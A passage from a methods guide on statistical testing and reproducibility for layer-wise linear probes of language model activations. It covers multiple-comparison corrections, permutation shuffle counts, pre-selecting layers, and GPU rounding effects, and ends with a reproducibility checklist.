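1. Sort the 32 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by 32, the next by 31, and so on down to 1.
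3. Stop at the first product above 0.05. All layers before that point pass.

Suppose the researcher runs 1,000 shuffles at each layer. At ten layers, no shuffled score reaches the real one, so each of those layers has a p-value of 1/1,001. At an eleventh layer, one shuffled score reaches the real one, so the p-value is 2/1,001. Bonferroni multiplies this by 32, which gives 0.064, so the layer fails. Holm multiplies it by 22, which gives 0.044, so the layer passes. Holm's method assumes only that each p-value is individually valid, and it works however strongly the layers are correlated. Li and Kim used it to adjust their t-tests.

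Benjamini and Hochberg's method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the layers that pass. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA*, a guide to combining brain-imaging studies, stresses that this is a different error from the family-wise one. The procedure also starts with sorted p-values:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/32, the second with 0.05 × 2/32, and so on up to 0.05 × 32/32.
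2. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its limit.
3. That layer passes, and so do all layers with smaller p-values, even if some of them missed their own limits.

The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. That kind of dependence is plausible for neighbouring layers but hard to check. A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence, but with 32 layers its limits are about four times stricter.

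If 20 layers pass, the method allows for about one false positive among them but doesn't show which layer it is. That is acceptable for a claim such as "The information is present from the middle layers onward", but too lenient for a claim about one particular layer, which needs Holm or the maximum-statistic test. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) applied the method more strictly by also requiring a significant effect in the same direction in all four of its models.

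The number of tests should include everything the researcher tried. Probing 32 layers at four token positions makes 128 tests, and probing for three properties makes 384.

### The maximum-statistic test

The maximum-statistic test puts the search itself inside the permutation test:

1. Train and score a probe at every layer with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels once. Train and score new probes at all 32 layers with this same shuffle, and record only the highest score.
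3. Repeat step 2 until there are *m* highest scores.
4. For each layer, let *b* be the number of these highest scores that reach the layer's real score. Its corrected p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

The best layer has the smallest of these p-values, which serves as the p-value for the whole scan. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, another brain-imaging paper, explains that the test works because a false positive occurs somewhere if and only if the highest score passes the threshold. Using the same shuffle at every layer preserves the correlations between layers, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate them.

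According to *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, this correction adds no assumptions to those of an ordinary permutation test. The labels still have to be exchangeable, so matched pairs or templates need the restricted shuffles described earlier. The scores should also vary by similar amounts at each layer when the labels are shuffled. If they don't, the test is still valid but will detect fewer real effects, because the noisiest layer will produce most of the highest scores and make it harder for the other layers to reach significance.

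*Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* checked permutation testing on real data with no true effect, by repeatedly dividing normal mice into two arbitrary groups and comparing maps of their brain activity. Permutation testing always kept the family-wise error rate at the intended 5%, while a common formula-based method produced at least one false positive in 62% of comparisons between individual pixels.

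The most likely programming error is to draw new shuffles at each layer. In scikit-learn, calling *permutation_test_score* with the same *random_state* at every layer produces the same shuffles each time. The function returns the score from each shuffle, so the researcher only has to take the highest score across layers for each shuffle.

### How many shuffles a correction needs

A permutation p-value can't be lower than 1/(m + 1), and Bonferroni multiplies it by the number of layers, *L*. For any layer to pass at 5%, L/(m + 1) has to be at most 0.05, so

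m ≥ 20L − 1

A search over 32 layers needs at least 639 shuffles, and with only 639, a layer passes only if no shuffled score reaches the real one. If one does, the researcher needs at least 1,279. Searching four token positions at each layer raises the minimum from 639 to 2,559.

| Method | What it limits | Fewest shuffles for one layer of 32 to pass at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni or Holm | Chance of any false positive | 639 |
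| Benjamini–Hochberg | Expected share of false positives | 639, or 39 if 16 layers have the smallest possible p-value |
| Maximum statistic | Chance of any false positive | 19 |

Jalal-Kamali's scan covered 20 layers with 200 shuffles each, so the smallest possible Bonferroni-corrected p-value is 20/201, or 0.0995. No layer could have passed at the 0.05 level, however good its probe. Holm's method also multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, so it passes none either. Benjamini and Hochberg's method passes at least the 16 layers with p = 1/201 (about 0.005), because the limit for the 16th-smallest p-value is 0.05 × 16/20 = 0.04.

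The maximum-statistic test can give a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005, for the whole scan using the same 200 shuffles. The real score beat every shuffled score at each of those 16 layers, so no shuffled score there reached the peak of 0.866. Shuffled scores at the four earliest layers almost certainly didn't reach it either. If each shuffle was the same at all 20 layers, the highest score from each shuffle was almost certainly below 0.866. The result therefore fails under Bonferroni because there were too few shuffles, not because the evidence is weak.

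*Refit the Probe* (2026) used enough random comparisons for its p-values to stay small after correction for multiple tests. It compared the effect of deleting a chosen direction from a model's activations with the effect of deleting each of 500 random directions, and applied Holm's method to eight such tests. The smallest possible corrected p-value was 8/501, or about 0.016, and the paper reports that all its corrected values were at most 0.02, close to that minimum.

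### Is Bonferroni too strict for neighbouring layers?

In most language models, each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so neighbouring layers share much of their content. If 32 layers behave like eight independent ones, the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by 32, is four times as strict as necessary. *PERMUTOOLS*, a software package for permutation tests, describes the Bonferroni and Holm corrections as often too conservative, and recommends the maximum statistic because it misses fewer real effects.

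In small experiments, the stricter correction may raise the passing score only slightly. In the running example, the passing score rises by one correct answer, from 16 out of 20 with a multiplier of eight (p = 0.047) to 17 with a multiplier of 32 (p = 0.041).

The maximum-statistic test doesn't always give a lower p-value, either. In another experiment, Robbani inserted activations from a prompt about one demographic group into a prompt about another, one layer at a time. He measured whether the model's predicted survey answers moved towards the first group's real answers. He then randomly flipped the sign of each pair's measured shift, using the same flip at all 32 layers, and recorded the highest test statistic across the layers.

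Layer 11 was the strongest layer for groups defined by race and political ideology. Its p-value was 0.0020 when tested alone and 0.066 under the maximum-statistic test. Bonferroni would have given 0.064, so accounting for the correlation between layers gained nothing. This may be because, with only 12 pairs of groups, random flips produced more extreme values of the statistic at other layers.

Robbani also ran the test on all 240 combinations of pair and question, wrongly treating them as independent, and got a p-value of 0.0005 after correcting for layers. That correction doesn't account for the dependence between combinations.

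The maximum-statistic test is the best default when the shuffles take little compute, because it accounts for the actual correlation between scores. Dividing by a guessed "effective number of layers" is riskier, since a researcher could pick the number after seeing the p-values. Correlation also makes a broad plateau of high scores weaker evidence than it looks, because a lucky set of prompts that raises the score at layer 20 will probably raise the scores at layers 19 and 21 too.

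### Choosing the layer before the test

Readers can miss a search over layers when it happens in a preliminary sweep. Zhao chose layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct because it best reflected the labels in a sweep over candidate layers, and then ran the permutation test on that layer alone. The p-value of 0.00498 doesn't account for the sweep, because the shuffled runs didn't repeat it.

No plausible sweep would raise a shuffled R² from near zero to 0.78, so the sweep can't explain the main result. Small differences between models are less certain. Layer 24 beat one of the four sentence-embedding models by only 0.023 in R², and some of that lead could come from choosing the best layer.

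Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on data kept separate from the final test. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cross-validated all 32 layers on its training data and took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC, so the choice couldn't bias the evaluation results. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, chose its layer on a separate validation set and warns readers not to treat the validation curve as independent confirmation of that choice. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) reports the layer with the best test score, but calls it an "oracle" and says that this is not a valid way to choose a layer.

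In the running example, the researcher could cross-validate probes from all 32 layers on the 80 training prompts, pick one layer, and test its probe once on the 20 test prompts. A score of 18 out of 20 would then still have a p-value of 0.0002, with no correction needed for the number of layers searched.

Researchers can also specify the layer in the analysis plan. Robbani had chosen layer 11 from his earlier measurements before running the layer-by-layer experiment. This allowed him to report p = 0.0020, which remained significant after correction for the 12 tests he ran at layers chosen this way. If he had not chosen the layer beforehand, the same data would have given a p-value of 0.066.

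A probe trained on one fixed layer can miss a property that appears in another. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that the best depth depended on the model and the type of bias, and that the best layer's AUROC was 0.9 to 6.0 points higher than the last layer's in its harder setting. It recommends scanning the layers of every model. A plan can specify the search instead of a single layer, for example "all 32 layers, last token, five penalties, maximum-statistic test with 1,000 shuffles". It should also specify the label definition, the rules for excluding prompts, the score and the result that would count as failure.

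A plan can also combine the layers' scores into one number, such as their average, which needs only a single test. *Excess Separability* tests a weighted sum of the scores, with weights fixed beforehand. This made a correction for multiple layers unnecessary, but it did not prevent other errors. The paper's only significant result had p = 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once the calculation included the uncertainty in an estimated baseline.

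Acharya and colleagues fixed their decision criteria in advance and kept later findings separate. They noticed that a signal appeared at an earlier relative depth in larger models, with p = 0.0009 in one of four analyses. But the other three p-values were between 0.07 and 0.31, and the team had only 12 layers in which to locate the signal, so they called the analysis exploratory and didn't claim the pattern as a finding.

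Preregistration is most convincing when the data don't exist yet. Once the activations are saved, a researcher can scan 32 layers in minutes, and a dated plan can't prove that nobody did so before writing it. Jalal-Kamali's study of response types suggests a practical compromise. A hypothesis about which models resist certain instructions came from reading responses to the first 20 prompts in each category. Jalal-Kamali fixed a single comparison before collecting the main data, and it held on the 80 prompts not used to form the hypothesis.

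## Making a single-GPU probing experiment reproducible

A plan fixed in advance shows what a researcher meant to do, but other people also need to check what the researcher did. The first check is reproduction, which tests whether the same data and code give the same numbers. Replication looks for the same finding in newly collected data.

In the running example, a colleague who reruns the code on the same 100 prompts is attempting a reproduction. The probe should again classify 18 of the 20 test prompts correctly and make the same two mistakes. If the colleague writes 100 new prompts instead, that is an attempted replication, and they should expect a somewhat different score.

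A successful reproduction doesn't make a result valid, because if test data leaks into training, it will leak in the same way on every rerun. Gupta (2026), in *The Geometry of Saturation*, trained small classifiers on features of images and medical records, and a full rerun matched the original accuracies to the last bit. But one passage in the paper says that Gupta fitted the PCA separately for each trial, using only that trial's training examples, while another says that Gupta fitted it once per task on all the examples, which would include the test examples. The rerun would match in either case, so readers have to check the public code to find out which description is right.

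### What can change on a rerun

| What differs | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Model revision | The weights, tokenizer or chat template, which a developer can update without changing the model's name |
| Chat template | The text around the prompt, and often which token comes last |
| Padding | Where the last real token is when prompts of different lengths share a batch |
| Numerical precision | How coarsely the computer rounds |
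| Batch size | The order in which the GPU adds numbers |
| GPU type and library versions | Which algorithms the software chooses |
| Split seed | Which prompts the probe is trained and tested on |
| Probe seed | The probe's starting weights and the order of its training examples |

Mistakes with the template or padding can change what the probe measures. A chat template wraps the prompt in markers that show who is speaking, so the last token may be a marker instead of the prompt's last word. Some templates also insert the current date, so the same code can produce a different input the next day. If a program pads short prompts on the right and then reads the last position, it gets the activation of a padding token.

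A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, so the same seed gives the same sequence of numbers. In the running example, the split seed matters much more than the probe seed because it determines which 20 prompts the probe has to classify. The probe seed hardly matters for a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, because any training data has a single best set of weights, which the software will find from any starting point if it runs long enough. The probe seed can affect neural-network probes and logistic regressions that stop training early.

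### Why batch size changes the activations

Because computers round after each addition, a sum can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, the numbers just above 256 go up in steps of two. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 has the same result. But adding the two 1s first gives 256 + 2 = 258. PyTorch, the software library most researchers use to run language models, therefore doesn't guarantee identical results even for mathematically identical calculations.

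When a model multiplies an activation by a matrix of weights, each number in the result may be the sum of 4,096 products. A GPU divides the products into groups, adds up several groups at once and then combines the subtotals. The grouping can depend on the shape of the input, including the number of prompts in the batch. A prompt may therefore get slightly different activations in a batch of 4 than in a batch of 16, although the prompts in a batch don't exchange information. GPUs often keep the subtotals in a more precise format, which makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove them.

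Willison (2025) quotes a post in which Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab argue that commercial services give varying results mainly because they group users' requests into batches, and the batch size changes with demand. A common alternative explanation is that parts of the GPU finish in an unpredictable order. They argue that this is not the main problem, because a language model processing a text usually performs no additions whose order depends on which part finishes first. A researcher with one GPU can choose the batch size and keep it fixed.

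### What PyTorch's deterministic mode fixes

According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the setting *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)*, often called deterministic mode, selects algorithms that always give the same output for the same input, and raises an error if an operation has no such algorithm. It doesn't set any seeds, so PyTorch, NumPy and Python's random module each need one, as does any separate NumPy generator the code creates.

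Deterministic mode may matter less for extracting activations than its name suggests. PyTorch has four implementations of attention, the step in which a language model combines information from different tokens. All four are deterministic even without this mode when the model only processes text. By default, three of them can vary between runs when PyTorch calculates how to update the weights, but a probing experiment does not change the network's weights.

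The four implementations add numbers in different orders, so switching between them can change the activations. Deterministic mode disables one of the four, even if the program never trains the model, so turning it on can change the activations slightly. A researcher should either turn it on before the first extraction or leave it off throughout.

PyTorch doesn't guarantee the same results across releases, across platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU, even with the same seeds. In deterministic mode, an input gets the same activations every time it runs in the same batch of 4, but it may get different ones in a batch of 16.

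### How many of a probe's answers change

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured whether such differences affect probes. Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and the number formats float32, bfloat16 and float16. The probes predicted whether a sentence from a film review was positive and whether a text message was spam. Khatri recorded activations at four depths for the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens.

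Khatri trained each probe on activations from one setup, always with a batch size of 4, and tested it on activations from the other setups. Of the 864 probes trained, some logistic regressions and some small neural networks, only 768 were usable. In float16, which can't represent numbers above 65,504, most of Gemma's activations became invalid.

At the last prompt token, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points across 1,392 comparisons, and in 74% of them it didn't change at all. The larger test set had 1,066 sentences, so 0.47 points is a net change of five answers.

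Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change, because a new mistake cancels out a new correct answer, so Khatri also compared the final-layer probes' answers one by one. At the last prompt token, only 0.076% of them changed. When the model ran in float32 and only the batch size varied, none of 201,960 answers changed at any of the four positions.

Changing the batch size affected results less in float16 than in bfloat16. Float16 stores three more binary digits of each number, so its rounding errors are about an eighth of the size. The activations of the two larger models shifted by about 1% in bfloat16 and 0.15% in float16. The share of changed answers at the last prompt token was 0.14% in bfloat16 and 0.018% in float16.

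Answers changed more often when the probe was applied to generated text, because the text also changed. A language model's top two candidates for the next token are sometimes almost tied, so a tiny rounding difference can change which one it chooses. The model then generates every later token from a different text. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of the texts and the 20th for 25%.

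At the 20th token, the probes' answers changed for 12.9% of the texts whose generated tokens had diverged, compared with 0.15% of those whose tokens matched. Over all texts, 2.8% of the answers changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points on average, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden most of these changes.

It is unclear how well these results apply to an experiment with 100 prompts. Khatri's probes were trained on thousands of examples for fairly easy tasks. A probe trained on 80 prompts may have more test prompts close to its boundary, where small shifts in the activations can change its prediction. The comparisons also kept each trained probe fixed and changed only the test activations, but someone who repeats the whole experiment will also retrain the probe on slightly different activations.

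Khatri also trained each probe with only one seed, so we can't tell whether a new training seed would cause a change larger or smaller than 0.47 points. The effect of the GPU type is also uncertain. The two larger models didn't fit on the main GPU in float32 and ran on a bigger one, so for them the GPU and the number format changed together.

### What a changed answer does to 20 test prompts

With 20 test prompts, one changed answer moves the accuracy by five points, more than ten times the largest change Khatri found at the last prompt token. A changed answer should be rare if the probe reads the prompt. If each answer has a 0.076% chance of changing, the chance that at least one of the 20 changes is 1.5%. For a probe that reads the 20th generated token, where 2.8% of answers changed, that chance is about 43%.

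In the running example, the probe gets 18 answers right, which gives a coin-toss p-value of 0.0002. If one answer changed, the p-value would be 0.0013 (17 correct) or 0.00002 (19 correct), and the probe would still clearly beat guessing. For a probe with 15 correct answers, losing one would raise the p-value from 0.021 to 0.058, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

If a colleague's rerun on another GPU gets 17 instead of 18, rounding is a plausible explanation, especially if the probe's probability for the changed prompt was close to 50%. A difference of three or four prompts is too large for rounding alone if the probe reads the last prompt token. The template, the split or the model revision has probably changed.

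Rounding can affect the labels too. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, the labels depended on whether the model put off the task, so they came from generated text. Repeating such an experiment with a different batch size could produce different responses, and therefore different labels, even if the activations at the last prompt token hardly changed. The researcher should save and reuse the responses. If the probe reads generated tokens, Khatri suggests running the saved text through the model again under fixed settings before probing. The alternative is to use GPU routines whose results don't depend on the batch size.

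### Extract the activations once

A rerun is much easier to check if the language model has to run only once. In the running example, the researcher can proceed as follows:

1. **Save the exact input.** This means the token numbers after the software has applied the chat template, along with the model's revision identifier.
2. **Run the prompts one at a time.** With a batch size of 1, the prompts need no padding and can't affect each other's rounding. A hundred short prompts should take minutes at most.
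3. **Save the last-token activations.** There are 33 vectors per prompt, one before the first layer and one after each of the 32 layers. In 32-bit precision, they take up 100 × 33 × 4,096 × 4 bytes, or about 54 MB.
4. **Check the file.** It should contain no infinite or invalid values, and the vectors should match the right layers. Because the list starts with the input to the first layer, its entry 20 is the output of the 20th layer if the count starts at zero.
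5. **Extract everything again with a batch size of 8.** Comparing the probe's answers on both sets of activations shows how sensitive this particular probe is to rounding.

The model has to run in a 16-bit format because in float32 it would take up 32 GB, too much for the GPU. Float16 rounds less than bfloat16, but the researcher has to check that no activation exceeds float16's range. Saving the 16-bit activations in 32-bit precision leaves their accuracy unchanged, and ordinary CPU software can read the file.

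Saving the split to a file as a list of prompt IDs is also more reliable than saving only a seed, because a new library version may shuffle differently, and sorting the prompts differently changes the split even with the same seed. Khatri split two of the datasets with a hash, a fixed calculation on each text that decides which part of the split it goes into. This works well for thousands of texts, but with 100 prompts it could easily produce an unbalanced test set. It can also put two wordings of the same template into different parts.

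The researcher should save the probe's predicted probability for every prompt at every layer, along with the true label and the fold. Readers can then, without training a probe, calculate a confidence interval, compare two layers with McNemar's test, or count each template as one trial.

Saved files can also answer questions that come up later. Khatri had not recorded the generated tokens, but had saved the models' scores for every possible next token at four positions. The models always picked the highest-scoring token, so Khatri could work out the tokens at those positions without rerunning the models. Khatri could not detect differences at other positions, so it is better to save all the generated tokens from the start.

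### Running 160,000 probes on a CPU

Once the activations are in a file, the researcher no longer needs the GPU. Suppose five-fold cross-validation on the 80 training prompts chooses the best of 32 layers, and a final probe at that layer classifies the 20 test prompts. A permutation test has to repeat the whole procedure for every shuffle. With 1,000 shuffles, the search requires

32 layers × 1,000 shuffles × 5 folds = 160,000 probes

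plus 1,000 final probes. If one probe takes 50 milliseconds to train, the 160,000 take about 2.2 hours on one processor core, or 17 minutes on eight.

There is an exact way to make each probe cheaper. A logistic regression with an L2 penalty depends on the activations only through their dot products with each other, and 100 vectors can span at most 100 dimensions. The researcher can therefore describe each prompt with 100 coordinates instead of 4,096 numbers. If *H* is the 100 × 4,096 table of activations at one layer, a standard calculation called a QR decomposition (applied to *H* turned on its side) gives

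H = C × Q

where *C* is a 100 × 100 table of coordinates and the rows of *Q* are perpendicular directions of length 1. Because the dot products stay the same, a probe trained on *C* makes the same predictions as one trained on *H*, apart from rounding. Including the test prompts in this step causes no leakage, because the step doesn't select or discard anything. PCA is different if it keeps only some of the directions.

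If the researcher standardises the activations, they must do this first, using only the training part of each fold to compute the mean and standard deviation. Standardisation doesn't depend on the labels, so the researcher can reuse the results for all 1,000 shuffles if the folds stay the same.

If the folds stay fixed, shuffling all the labels freely would leave some folds unbalanced, which pushes scores below chance and could distort the choice of layer. Shuffling the labels separately within each fold and within the test set keeps the classes balanced everywhere. These shuffles also form a group, as a valid permutation test requires. Matched pairs and templates still need their own restricted shuffles.

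Other savings change the experiment slightly:

- Searching every fourth layer reduces the 160,000 probes to 40,000, but might miss the best layer.
- Using 200 shuffles instead of 1,000 reduces them to 32,000, but raises the smallest attainable p-value to about 0.005.
- Least-squares probes, the shortcut in *Excess Separability*, need far less computation but aren't the same classifier as logistic regression.
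- A stopping rule fixed in advance can end the test early if the probe is weak. Under a rule that Besag and Clifford proposed in 1991, the researcher might stop once ten shuffled scores have reached the real one, and report ten divided by the number of shuffles so far. A strong probe will still need all 1,000.

The shuffles don't depend on each other, so they can run on several cores at once. Gupta used each trial's number as its seed, so anyone can rerun trial 37 without running the earlier ones. Seeding each shuffle the same way also keeps the result from depending on the number of cores. Saving the shuffled labels is safer still, and at one byte per label, 1,000 shuffles of 100 labels take only 100 KB.

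### What recent papers document

Conferences already use checklists to ask authors for their hardware and running time, and several recent papers show that a small experiment may need little of either. These papers also differ in what they repeated, which matters more for judging the results than hardware or running time.

| Paper | Hardware and time | Seeds | What it repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
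| Khatri | One NVIDIA L4 GPU, plus an A100 for the larger models in float32 | One seed, 42 | Training all the probes again from the saved activations, with identical accuracies |
| Gupta | MacBook Pro, CPU only, about 3 hours | Seeds 0 to 49, one per trial | The entire experiment, with identical accuracies |
| Usama and Chang | One RTX 5090, plus two A100s for the largest models, about 30 GPU-hours and 15 CPU-hours | Five listed seeds | Five-fold cross-validation with each seed |
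| Reblitz-Richardson | One MacBook Pro with 24 GB of memory | Ten seeds for tests with added noise | Training each probe 200 times on resampled examples |

Khatri's and Gupta's reruns are reproductions. Khatri's rerun matched the original accuracy on all 7,776 test results, which shows that probe training gives the same result when the seed and activations stay the same. Someone who started from the prompts on another GPU might still get slightly different numbers.

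Usama and Chang list the seeds, the bfloat16 format and the penalty strength, and have published their code, so others can recreate their folds. Their results across five seeds show how much the division into folds matters. Wang and colleagues ran their control tasks with three seeds as well, so neither the control results nor the results they are compared with depend on a single run.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the directions learned by probes for six moral concepts, such as care and fairness. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences, with 8 pairs held out for testing. Because each probe had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences, its direction could easily have depended on a few of them. To test how stable the directions were, the study resampled the pairs 200 times and retrained the probes. This is closer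 to replication, although every sentence still came from the same collection. The paper also states that one of its permutation tests couldn't give a p-value below 0.10, because six concepts can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways.

Clear documentation also helps readers find weaknesses. In *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space*, Subramanian, Bettadapura and Sathish (2026) trained probes to predict 30 readers' brain activity from a language model's activations. They kept all the words of a sentence in the same fold, but report that they fitted their PCA on all 12,200 unique words, including those in the test folds. A reader can therefore see that some information leaked and judge that the effect is probably small, since the PCA didn't use the brain data. They also report using ten shuffles for their control, which is enough to show that the score falls to about zero but too few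 to give a p-value below 0.09.

### A checklist

For an experiment like the running example, the repository should contain:

- the prompts, with IDs, labels, and the template or pair each one belongs to
- any prompts the researcher excluded, with the reasons
- the token numbers that went into the model, and any generated responses
- the model's revision, number format, batch size and padding
- the GPU type, library versions, attention implementation and deterministic-mode setting
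- the activations, with a note on how the layers are numbered
- the splits and the shuffled labels, as files
- the code for preprocessing, training and testing, with its seeds
- the probe's probability for every prompt at every layer, and the score from every shuffle

The paper itself should give:

- the number of correct answers and test prompts, with a confidence interval
- every layer, token position, setting and prompt version the researcher tried, and how they chose the final one
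- what the test shuffled, how many shuffles it used, and how many reached the real score
- the score of a simple baseline on the same test prompts
- what the researcher reran, and how many answers changed

If the prompts are too sensitive to publish, the researcher can still share the splits, predictions and shuffled scores. Activations need more care, because others may be able to recover some of the prompt text from them.

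### A results paragraph

Suppose the probe in the running example gets all 20 test prompts right, and the paper reports only "accuracy 1.00, p = 0.0000". The following paragraph, with invented results, could replace it:

The probe labelled 20 of 20 held-out prompts correctly (exact 95% confidence interval 83% to 100%). The full set of 100 prompts has 50 per class, with no shared templates or source texts. Cross-validation on the other 80 prompts selected layer 20 from all 32 layers. A permutation test repeated this selection and the training on 1,000 shuffles of the labels. None of the resulting probes labelled all 20 test prompts correctly, so p = 0.001, the smallest value this test can return. A classifier based on word counts got 15 of the same 20 prompts right. The probe's advantage over it is not statistically significant (exact McNemar test, five prompts against none, p = 0.06). The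 activations come from the last prompt token of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in bfloat16 with a batch size of 1. A rerun from the saved activations gave identical predictions, and a second extraction with a batch size of 8 changed none of the 20 test answers. The repository contains the prompts, activations, splits, shuffled labels and predictions.
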